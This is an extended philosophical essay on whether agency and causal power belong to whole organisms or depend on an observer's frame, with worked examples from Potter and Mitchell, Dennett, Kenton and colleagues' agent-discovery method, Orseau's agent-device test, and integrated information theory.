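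The example shows that the pathway is not the complete cause, but the complete cause might still be a larger part of the cell, such as the pathway together with whatever registers the cell's reserves. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) raise this objection, as Cuciniello (2026) reports in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*. They argue that whenever a whole organism seems to control something, particular parts of it are in control, such as the neurons of an animal escaping from a predator. The generators in a power grid also depend on one another, yet few people would call the grid an agent. In later work on development, Potter and Mitchell themselves accept that holism alone is not enough for agency.

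Agent-level normativity, the idea that things can be good or bad for an organism as a whole, is supposed to explain how the organism can cause what its parts do not. Food, for example, is good for the whole bacterium, not for its flagellum. Most cells in an animal's body cannot produce offspring of their own, so natural selection favours cells that help the whole animal survive and reproduce. Potter and Mitchell add that only an agent can have beliefs and intentions, so what matters causally is that the agent has the intention.

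A defender of event causation could agree with this, since she also holds that the cause is the person's wanting light, an event that involves the person. Potter and Mitchell reply that all such states together, with the history that gives them meaning, simply are agent causation. This lets them answer C. D. Broad's question about timing, since the person can act at 6.02 rather than 6.01 because the person's overall state has changed. But it also makes their disagreement with event causation look largely verbal.

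Historicity raises a further problem. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp, but the electrician's wiring explains why that switch controls that lamp. Similarly, food triggers the bacterium's swimming, but the cell responds this way because earlier bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants. If chance assembled an exact duplicate of the bacterium, it would swim in the same way but have no such history. Potter and Mitchell treat historicity, like their other criteria, as necessary for agency, so the duplicate would not be an agent. Agent causation in their sense is therefore not intrinsic by David Lewis's test, which requires exact duplicates to share all their intrinsic properties, though an organism's history is as objective as its mass.

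### A neuron with five inputs

Their main reply to Kim relies on multiple realisability. A neuron fires when the charge from its inputs reaches a threshold, and otherwise the charge leaks away. Imagine a simple one with five inputs, each on or off, that fires when at least three are on. There are 32 possible patterns:

| Inputs that are on | Number of patterns | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|
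| 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |

Suppose inputs 1, 2 and 4 are on and the neuron fires. The exact pattern is the microstate, and "at least three inputs are on" is the macrostate. If input 5 had been on instead of input 4, the microstate would have been different but the neuron would still have fired. It would have fired with 15 of the 31 other patterns. It would not have fired if fewer than three inputs had been on, which is the case in the remaining 16. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the effect depends on the macrostate.

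In 2009 the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea against the exclusion argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not. The macrostate passes this test, but the microstate fails it because the neuron might have fired without that microstate, even though the microstate is enough to make it fire. Since a sufficient condition need not be a cause, we can accept that physical events have sufficient physical conditions without concluding that nothing else can cause them.

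Kim claimed that his conclusion also follows if a cause is roughly a condition without which the effect would not have occurred. The neuron example suggests otherwise, but Kim preferred to think of a cause as something that produces its effect, for instance by transferring energy. On this view, the charge from inputs 1, 2 and 4 made the neuron fire, and the fact that three inputs were enough added no charge.

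Kim also thought that dependence of this kind was too easy to find. If a knife had cast no shadow, it would not have been there to cut anything, but the shadow did not cause the wound. We can rule out the shadow by removing it with a second lamp, because the knife still cuts. Michael Baumgartner has objected that we cannot test a macrostate this way, because we cannot change it while leaving the microstate as it is. James Woodward replies that we do not have to hold the microstate fixed when the macrostate cannot change without it. That seems reasonable, since nobody can change the total on a bill while leaving every item the same. But the same fact means that no intervention could reveal a power in the total beyond the power of the items.

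The neuron example has two further limits. First, "at least three inputs are on" is already a physical description, so Kim could accept it as the cause and still deny that anything non-physical or irreducible is at work. Second, the inputs to one neuron are a tiny part of an animal. Potter and Mitchell recognise that patterns of activity might determine what the animal does just as atoms might, which is one reason they bring in history and meaning. Researchers on causal emergence hope to measure extra causal power at the larger scale, but whether this is possible is a separate question.

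### Choosing what to compare

The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. When inputs 1, 2 and 4 are on, turning off any one of them stops the neuron from firing, but turning on input 3 or 5 does not. So the exact pattern does make a difference if we compare it with one in which input 4 is off. If all five inputs had been on, no single change would have stopped the neuron from firing.

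We also choose which effect to explain. Suppose that each input beyond the third makes the neuron fire a millisecond earlier. Reaching the threshold then explains why the neuron fired, but to explain why it fired when it did, we need to know how many inputs were on. Critics of List and Menzies have made the same point about behaviour, which may vary with the physical details of the mental state behind it.

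Once we have chosen the effect and the alternatives, the neuron's threshold determines whether the exact pattern matters, so the answer is not entirely up to us. The rest of the nervous system can also give us a reason to choose one effect over another. Potter and Mitchell note that the exact timing of a spike often makes no difference to the neuron that receives it, although it does in some specialised systems, such as hearing.

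The same reasoning applies to the person at the switch. If she had not wanted light, she would not have pressed it. If she had wanted light but her neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern, she would probably have pressed it anyway, perhaps with her finger at another angle. Her wish can therefore be a cause of the pressing, and the exact neural pattern can be a cause of the angle, without either ruling out the other.

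### What does quantum indeterminacy add?

Potter and Mitchell think none of this would be enough if each microscopic state determined the next. They point out that quantum theory gives only probabilities for what happens next, and regard this indeterminacy as necessary for any higher-level causation.

But we can restate the exclusion argument in terms of probabilities. We replace the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause with the claim that earlier physical events fix its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the change as unimportant, and Kim allows for laws of chance in his account of how mental states depend on physical ones.

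Suppose a neuron fires when three of its inputs are on but not when only two are, and the physical state of a person's brain gives a 90% chance of three and a 10% chance of two. On 1,000 occasions with the same physical state, the neuron should fire about 900 times. If the agent could raise this to 950, the physical state would not have fixed the probability. If the figure stays at 900, the agent has added nothing to what the physical state fixed.

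Potter and Mitchell argue that evolution and learning produce structures that constrain what happens in an organism, not that the agent overrides these probabilities. But these structures are part of the organism's physical state, so the 90% already reflects their effects.

Their argument from multiple realisability does not seem to need indeterminacy. It works for our neuron, which is deterministic because each of its 32 input patterns has exactly one result. The threshold even protects the result from some random events, because the neuron fires whether input 4 or input 5 joins inputs 1 and 2. In a deterministic world, the past rules out every pattern except the one that occurred, but we can still know what the neuron would have done with another. Similarly, an engineer can know that a bridge would collapse under a 50-tonne lorry even if no such lorry could have come that day.

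Indeterminacy may matter more for free will, which Potter and Mitchell distinguish from agent causation. Potter (2025) argues in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* that modern physics does not support the view that the past determines our choices. He proposes a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent controls the choice enough that it is not just luck. His account bears on whether the person could have left the lamp off, but not on whether she or her neurons turned it on.

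### Organisms that maintain themselves

Another defence of the whole organism as a cause goes back to Immanuel Kant, who described a living thing as "both cause and effect of itself". Kant thought we could use this idea only as a guide in studying organisms, but supporters of the organisational account try to make scientific sense of it.

Supporters of whole-organism causation distinguish processes from constraints. A constraint steers a process and stays stable while the process runs. An amoeba's membrane, for example, controls what enters and leaves the cell. The cell has to keep repairing the membrane, so over a longer period the membrane is a process too. In an organism, the constraints maintain one another. The heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart. Supporters call this arrangement closure of constraints. The water cycle lacks it, because the Sun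 drives the cycle but does not depend on it.

On this account, the whole is the network of relations between the constraints. The whole affects the heart in the sense that what the heart does depends on the lungs, the blood vessels and so on. Cuciniello takes this to answer DiFrisco and Gawne, since no extra entity controls the parts. The account gives us a reason not to attribute everything to one part, but it does little to answer Kim, who could accept that parts have certain powers when they are organised together. Proponents of integrated information theory respond to the exclusion problem differently, by using φ to decide whether the whole or its parts count as the cause.

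The philosopher Thomas Teufel doubts that a whole could cause itself. If a whole is just its parts, then replacing some of them produces a different whole, and an earlier thing has caused a later one, as happens everywhere in nature. If it is the same whole at both times, it seems to be a cause of its own causes. Cuciniello replies that the pattern of relations stays the same while the matter changes, much as a chess club can outlast its first members. This avoids the paradox if the pattern does stay the same.

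Cuciniello argues that this condition limits the kind of purpose the account can explain. The account works well for self-maintenance. When somebody loses a kidney, the other grows and takes over the work, and we can say that it does so to keep the body going. Development is harder to explain. If a tadpole's only purpose were to preserve its organisation, it would keep its gills and tail, but its own regulatory systems dismantle them.

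Supporters of a newer version of the account answer that regulation sets new goals as the animal develops. To explain what determines how the regulatory systems work, they sometimes point to evolution. But if natural selection has set the tadpole's goals, they are no longer obviously the tadpole's own. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that the self-maintaining system might be the whole lineage, whose members help to shape their own evolution. That might save the idea of natural purpose, but some of that purpose would then lie outside the individual animal.

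### A matter of degree

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) distinguish sharply between living and non-living things. Organisms make and maintain themselves, so some things really are good or bad for them, whereas the purposes of machines and algorithms come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues therefore reject the view that we merely treat organisms as if they were agents. But the distinction looks less sharp if an organism's goals come from evolution, because some of its purposes may then come from outside the individual too.

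Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, also find agency in every living thing. They define it broadly enough to include a cell's metabolism and the growth of grass, and they deliberately set aside the problem of causality. Accepting that all organisms are by nature agents in this sense therefore doesn't settle whether the dog or its muscles broke the vase.

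Potter and Mitchell, by contrast, think that organisms meet their eight criteria to different degrees. A property that comes in degrees can still be intrinsic, as mass is, so this does not show that agency is only a useful way of describing organisms. We do have to decide where to draw the line between agents and other things, just as we decide how heavy a parcel must be to count as heavy.

Comparing the agency of two organisms also requires choosing how to weight their scores. Suppose one scores 9 for integration and 3 for endogenous activity, while another scores 5 and 6. If we add the scores, the first has more agency, by 12 to 11. If we count endogenous activity twice, the second has more, by 17 to 15. Potter and Mitchell avoid this problem by rejecting any single measure and giving each organism a profile instead. The separate scores could still describe real features of the organisms,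 just as two people's heights and weights are facts about them whichever person we call bigger.

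## Does being an agent depend on choices the observer makes?

Potter and Mitchell base their account of agency on how an organism works. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from how we predict what a system will do, which seems to make agency depend partly on who is predicting.

### Stances and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what we know about how a thing is built. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player takes the intentional stance when she expects a computer to protect its queen, which she can do without knowing anything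 about its circuits.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on interpretation. Dennett draws on both views, holding that belief is objective but that we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance.

Dennett's best-known defence of this position, in *The intentional stance*, involves Martians who know enough physics to predict every human movement, and even, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing price of shares. If treating people as agents were only a shortcut for creatures who are bad at physics, people would not be agents from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker types an order for 500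 shares, but would miss the fact that he could have placed the same order by telephone.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls what the Martians miss a real pattern. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) explains that such patterns depend on whether we can compress the data. For example, suppose a string of 100 digits alternates between 0 and 1, except for five errors. Listing the digits takes 100 bits. Saying "alternate, except at these five places" takes 7 bits for each place, or 35 bits, plus a few for the rule. The string has this shorter description whether or not anyone notices it, and almost no random string has one.

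A pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but an observer may have to choose between patterns. For example, one biographer might describe a politician as ambitious with lapses into kindness, while another describes the same politician as kind with lapses into ambition. Dennett thought that if both descriptions predicted the politician's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them right.

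### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that nothing is an agent except relative to a frame. They start from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009. As Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, report, the original definition has three conditions. An agent establishes its own individuality, it is more active than its surroundings in their interaction, and norms regulate what it does. Abel and colleagues split the last condition into having a goal and adapting behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of the resulting four conditions requires a prior choice, which we can illustrate with a thermostat:

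| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example of the choice for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | Whether the heater is part of it |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to consider | Whether to include the cold air that triggers the switch |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | Whether "keep the room at 20°C" is its goal or only its effect |
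| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | Whether switching on in the cold is adaptation or one fixed rule |

For boundaries, Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning program that uses a random number generator. We could count the generator as part of the program or part of its surroundings, and this choice changes some of the quantities researchers calculate for the program. On the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall moves, but the energy comes from elsewhere. They think what counts as the source depends on the variables in our causal model.

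One argument is that we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal could have the goal of sending it, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A related result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. A system that values all outcomes equally has no reason to prefer any action, so this "goal" is consistent with everything it might do.

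The engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. We could call a thermostat adaptive because it switches on in the cold and off in the warm, or say that it never changes because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, and say that they have neither a formal proof nor a rigorous definition of a frame. The argument also has a gap, because a combination of conditions can be independent of the observer even if each condition depends on her. For example, whether a town lies to the north or to the south depends on where the traveller is, but no town lies both north and south of any traveller. Abel and colleagues also make some claims only about "many" systems, or claim only that certain cases exist, so a person might still count as an agent in every plausible frame, and a rock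 in none.

They have also weakened the condition about boundaries. In the original definition an agent has to establish its own individuality, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that there be a boundary. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, explain why the difference matters. If an outside agent has to draw the boundary, we need to ask what makes that outsider an agent, and so on without end. A bacterium makes and repairs its own membrane, but a thermostat does not make its own casing. On the original definition, the thermostat therefore seems to fail wherever we draw the line. (Proponents of integrated information theory also think that the system fixes its own boundary, through φ.)

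Abel and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that choosing a boundary may only specify which system we are asking about, but reply that their case also rests on the other conditions.

### A mouse on the ice

Their argument about the source of action relies on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

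Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

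If it tries to go left, its chance is only 0.3. We can repeat the calculation for other conditions:

| Slips the wrong way | Cheese is on the right | Chance if it tries right | Chance if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Experimenters can change the ice or the cheese while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the mouse changes direction. They have to keep each change in place for many trials, because the mouse cannot respond to a change it has no way to learn about.

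Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters deliver the cheese equally often wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would suggest that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenters could then restore the original arrangement but move the mouse to a random square, whichever way it tries to go. If it stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been choosing its direction because of what that direction led to.

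Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available option, which real mice don't always do.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, a computer program that has finished learning may fail while the process that trained it passes. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple systems often get their apparent purposes from whatever made them. It also means the result depends on whether we count the designers as part of the system.

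### How an agent drops out of a model

The verdict also depends on which variables we include. The full model of the mouse has three: the direction it chooses, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. If we leave some of them out, the same method gives different answers:

| Variables in the model | What the method labels a decision | What it labels a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, square, cheese | Direction | Cheese |
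| Direction, square | Direction | Square |
| Square, cheese | Square | Cheese |
| Direction | Nothing | Nothing |

If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse seems to care about the square for its own sake. If it leaves out the direction, the square looks like a decision, because moving the cheese from right to left reduces the share of trials in which the mouse ends up on the right from 75% to 25%. If it keeps only the direction, there is nothing the mouse could be trying to influence, so the model no longer contains an agent.

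The number of agents can also change with the level of detail in the model. Some learning programs have an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals in a detailed model of such a program and a single agent in a coarser model, and they accept both descriptions as accurate.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on an arbitrary choice of variables. But an agent can be missing from a model and still exist in the world, just as a town can be missing from a map of rivers. Kenton and colleagues describe cases in which a goal exists "in reality" but not in the model. They also say that their method mistakenly counts a person and a robot as one agent when the two share exactly the same goal. That count can be mistaken only if the number of agents isn't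 simply whatever the model shows.

Barzegar and colleagues accept more openly that agency depends on perspective. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. A thing needs parts to build a model, so they conclude that an atom can be an agent if we regard it as a collection of particles but not if we regard it as a single unit. But an atom still has parts when we ignore them. Their other example is more convincing. The agents may be the ants or the whole anthill, depending on the scale we are interested in, and we can accept both without contradiction.

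MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give an example that helps explain what it might mean for agency to be relative to a frame. Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler, and one day the sprinkler breaks. In a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, he no longer has any agency, although he can still walk around his garden. He could be described as having lost his agency with respect to the lawn. Anyone who asks whether he has agency with respect to the lawn will get the same answer, just as anyone who asks how far the sprinkler is from the house will.

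### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. We can describe a system as a device, which follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal. An observer begins by giving the two descriptions equal probability. After watching the system, she calculates

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

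where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

Suppose a toy robot stands in a maze with five balloons. Each balloon has exactly one shortest route, which takes ten steps. We watch the robot follow the route to the red balloon. If it is an agent that wants one of the balloons, is equally likely to want any of them and never makes a mistake, the probability of this path is 1/5. If it is a device that moves at random in one of four directions at each step, the probability is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. So P(agent) is more than 99.999%.

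A different device could hold a list of moves for each of the five balloons and pick one list at random. The probability of the path is again 0.2. If this look-up device is the only alternative to the agent, P(agent) is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or one half. Watching the robot for longer will not change this if both descriptions keep making the same predictions.

An observer who thinks that both kinds of device are possible has to decide how likely each is:

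| Share of the device probability given to the look-up device | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| None | Over 99.999% |
| One thousandth | 99.9% |
| Half | 67% |
| All | 50% |

She need not pick these shares at random. Orseau and colleagues consider a rule that halves the weight of a description for every bit it adds. Listing ten moves in four directions takes 20 bits, so one particular list gets a weight of about one in a million, and the look-up device explains the moves no better than random movement does. She also has to decide what counts towards the length of the agent description. An agent needs some way of finding the shortest route, and leaving this out of the length gives agents an unfair advantage. Orseau and colleagues note that this could make everything look like an agent in a version of their rule that also penalises slow computation, so they suggest penalising agents to compensate.

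They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation favoured "device". When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" with a probability of about 99.9%. It also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. For 100 random moves, neither description predicted the moves well, and the calculation gave "device" a probability of 92%.

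In one test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Assuming that an agent never changes its goal, "device" was about a trillion times more likely than "agent". Once changes of goal were allowed, "agent" was more likely by an even larger factor. The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the observer's assumption about agents.

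Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it might mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent because the rock is just the right size to block the water. They add that the method cannot work well when there are few possible behaviours. A single choice between left and right takes one bit to describe, and no description in terms of goals could be shorter.

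The two methods can disagree even about sophisticated systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Saying that the network wants to win is much easier than listing its many numerical settings, so they think it strongly invites the intentional stance. But if its settings are fixed, the network will play the same moves even after we change the rules for winning. So by Kenton and colleagues' test, the network alone is not an agent, though the network together with its training may be.

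### Beliefs in a counter

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo ask whether the way a system changes physically is consistent with its having beliefs and goals. They do not compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters to the decision.

A simple counter illustrates the idea. Suppose a coin is biased 3 to 1, but we don't know whether it favours heads or tails. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one after each head and goes down by one after each tail. We can interpret a reading of n as the belief that the odds are 3ⁿ to 1 that the coin favours heads. According to Bayes' rule, each head should multiply these odds by 3 and each tail should divide them by 3, which is what happens when n goes up or down by one. After two heads the counter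 reads 2, which means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. A counter stuck at 2 could not be interpreted this way, because its reading would not respond to the evidence.

On this interpretation, the counter reasons correctly about the coin, but it isn't an agent because it has no goal. To interpret it as an agent, we have to add a goal and something it can do. For example, a lamp might light up whenever the reading is above 0. If we treat lighting the lamp as a bet on heads, the machine bets as a gambler would with the beliefs we attribute to the counter.

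But this is not the only interpretation that fits. We could equally suppose that the coin's bias is 2 to 1. A reading of 2 would then mean odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and the counter and lamp would work exactly as before. Whether an interpretation fits the machine is an objective matter, and neither of these fits a machine whose counter is stuck. But when several interpretations fit, the test gives us no way to choose between them. It also doesn't determine where the system ends, and Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that we may first have to explain how to separate a candidate system from the rest of the universe.

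According to Ohmura and colleagues, this line of work goes back to Simon McGregor, who argued in 2016 that Barandiaran's definition was hard to express mathematically. He proposed interpreting systems from the outside instead, without modelling how an action starts.

### Relative does not mean arbitrary

All of these methods require the observer to choose something. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because an observer makes it. An object's velocity also depends on which frame of reference we choose, but we don't get to choose what its velocity is in that frame.

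We can convert between choices of variables somewhat as we convert a velocity from one frame of reference to another. From the full model of the mouse, we can work out what each smaller model will show and why the smallest one contains no agent. The conversion works in only one direction, because we cannot recover the cheese from a model that leaves it out. This gives us a reason to trust the larger model when the two differ. We have no such reason to favor one frame of reference in physics, because no frame contains more information than the others.

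Some frames also predict the results of interventions better than others. Suppose the room is at 18°C and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. If we describe the thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20°C, we should expect it to turn the cooler off. If we describe it as a switch that closes below 20°C, we should expect the cooler to stay on, and it does. A person in charge of the same switch would notice the cold and turn the cooler off. Before the replacement, "wants the room to be at 20°C" predicted the behaviour of the person and the thermostat equally well, but afterwards it predicts only the person's.

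We can use the same standard to reject trivial goals. If the robot in the maze values all outcomes equally, each of its four moves has a probability of 1/4 at every step, so the probability of the path to the red balloon is again about one in a million. The goal is consistent with the path but does not help predict it. The rock's goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock does not help either, since the rock will behave the same way if we change what would convince people.

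Abel and colleagues suggest that we could turn Dennett's stance into a principle for choosing frames, by preferring those that predict or explain more. They leave open which principles are defensible. Kenton and colleagues advise, more practically, that we should know how to measure and set each variable, that its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. For example, "the mouse's square" and "whether the mouse is on the right" should not both be variables, because nobody could set them independently. None of this depends on the observer's tastes. But Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables that represent things we care about, and a vet and a pest controller may reasonably care about different things.

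Prediction will not settle every choice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adaptation can be fast or slow. Someone who feels cold can dress more warmly, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. We can measure how long each takes, but we can't determine by experiment how fast a system must adapt to count as an agent. That choice resembles calling a plant a weed, except that the measured times stay the same whatever we decide.

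### Behaviour and mechanism

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. This objection is good if the choice of frame is arbitrary, but weaker if a frame only fills in what a question left out, since Mr Jones's loss of control over his lawn is an objective fact about him and his sprinkler.

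Kagan and colleagues also think that behaviour can mislead us about agency. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain may be unable to carry out its intentions because of the state of the body. They therefore propose to look at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states, so that past inputs can matter, but they follow fixed rules.
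- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

They argue that only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. This would exclude the thermostat regardless of how useful we find it to talk about its goals.

However, it can be hard to say whether a system has changed its rules. Suppose a cell receives three identical pulses and responds with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. We could say that it multiplies each pulse by a number that goes up by one every time. Its rule then changes, which puts it in Class III. We could also say that it always multiplies a pulse by one more than the number of earlier pulses. The rule is then fixed and the cell only remembers how many pulses it has received, which puts it in Class II. Both descriptions fit every possible sequence of pulses. This is very close to Abel and colleagues' point about adaptivity. Kagan and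 colleagues could reply that we should look at which physical parts change, but we would still have to decide which of those parts hold the rule and which hold the memory.

Ohmura and colleagues raise a different objection, that predicting data from the intentional stance is not the same as finding the mechanism that causes the behaviour. They add that such interpretations depend on the kind of agency an observer has in mind, which might be pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals or determining one's own actions. The triangle on the grid is an example, because its classification changed when Orseau and colleagues allowed for switching between goals.

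Ohmura and colleagues want a mechanism that explains how an action starts inside the agent. In their model, states such as beliefs and desires exist at a coarser level than the body's physical states and follow their own laws. A goal changes at that level first, and feedback control then moves the body to match it. This provides a mechanism, but a physical controller presumably has to carry out the higher-level laws, so Kim's exclusion argument still needs an answer.

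They include Kenton and colleagues among those who model agents only from outside. This seems a little unfair, because intervening on a system can reveal more about it than watching it does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes simulations in which the experimenters changed two hidden variables and observed only a simulated agent's decision. They could usually work out how the variables were causally related, even when they let the agent make fairly poor choices. Similarly, if a doctor changed her treatments whenever the pattern of disease in a population changed, we could learn what causes what among her patients by watching which changes she responded to and how.

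But the experimenters calculated the simulated agent's best decisions from a correct description of each situation. Their results therefore show that the pattern of decisions contains causal information, but not where or how a real agent would store it. A thermostat with a mercury switch and one with a microchip can respond identically to every change in the room, so no experiment that only changes the room can tell them apart. That doesn't matter if being an agent depends only on what a system would do, but if it depends on what goes on inside, we have to examine the mechanism.

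## Can a system have causal power for itself, whatever an observer chooses?

We cannot tell where a system ends or how finely to describe it just by examining a mechanism. Proponents of integrated information theory think that the system's own causal structure determines both. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 to explain consciousness, and he and his collaborators have revised it several times since. It is also the most developed argument that causal power can belong to a system regardless of what an observer chooses.

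### From experience to causal power

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start with consciousness and ask what a physical system must be like to account for it. Neuroscientists usually work in the other direction, from the brain to consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues take it as certain that experience exists, because doubting it is itself an experience. They then list as axioms five properties that they believe every conceivable experience has. They leave out space, time and the sense of self, because we can conceive of experiences without them.

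Suppose a person wakes up and sees her bedroom. The experience is hers, and it is this experience rather than another. She sees the left and right sides of the room together, and nothing behind her head. For each axiom, Albantakis and colleagues propose a postulate, a requirement that the physical basis of an experience has to meet:

| Axiom | What every experience is like | What its physical basis must do |
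|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this one and no other | Pick out a specific past state and a specific next state |
| Integration | It is a whole | Do so as a whole, so that any cut makes a difference |
| Exclusion | It is definite, with nothing more or less in it | Do so as one definite set of units, at one grain |
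| Composition | It has a structure | Have subsets with causes and effects of their own |

The postulates concern causes because Albantakis and colleagues take physical existence to be cause-effect power, the ability both to be affected and to have effects. The first four postulates determine which systems are conscious, and composition is supposed to explain what their experiences are like.

### What two switches specify about themselves

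To see how the theory turns these requirements into numbers, we can return to the two switches that copy each other at every tick of a clock. Albantakis and colleagues measure how strongly a system in its present state specifies its next state by

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is the average probability of that next state when we set the system to each of its possible states equally often. If the present state makes no difference, p equals q and the result is zero.

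If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will certainly be off and B on, so p is 1. Only one of the four possible states leads there, so q is 1/4. The switches therefore specify their next state with log₂ 4 = 2 units of information. A similar formula measures how strongly the present state points back to a past one, and only the smaller result counts. For the switches, both results are 2.

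Now we cut the connection from A to B by replacing A's signal with random noise. A still copies B, but B ends up in the right position only half the time, so the probability of the expected next state falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 unit. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 unit, and cutting both loses 2.

Integrated information, φ, depends on the cut that makes the least difference. Cutting more connections tends to lose more, so Albantakis and colleagues divide each cut's loss by the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause, then compare the results. That maximum is 1 for a one-way cut and 2 for a two-way cut, so all three cuts come to 1 and tie. They break ties by choosing the cut with the largest original loss, which makes φ for the pair 2, not 1.

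They justify this rule with a principle of maximal existence, that what exists is what exists the most. But they also have a principle of minimal existence, that nothing exists more than the least it exists, and applying it to the tie would have given 1. The wiring of the switches does not determine which principle to use.

### How the maximum picks a boundary and a grain

Proponents of the theory find a system's boundary by calculating φ for every candidate system and calling the one with the highest value a complex. Switch A by itself has a φ of 0, because its next position depends only on B. The pair has a φ of 2, so the pair is the complex and its boundary runs around both switches.

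Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, tried this with eight simulated units. Five formed a ring with strong connections, a sixth mainly influenced itself, and the last two influenced each other but were very noisy. Of the 255 possible sets of one or more units, the sixth unit alone had the highest φ, 0.49. Among the sets that did not include it, the ring of five had the highest, 0.12, and the remaining noisy pair had 0.06. Four units of the ring scored much lower than all five because there was always a weak point at which to cut them, and adding an outside unit to the ring created a new weak point.

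The same method is supposed to choose the grain. If we take the tables for the two switches as they stand, without the theory's further rules for building larger units, we get:

| What we describe | Time step | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches, separately recorded | One tick | 2 |
| How many switches are on | One tick | 1.58 |
| Both switches, separately recorded | Two ticks | 0 |
| One switch alone | Two ticks | 1 |

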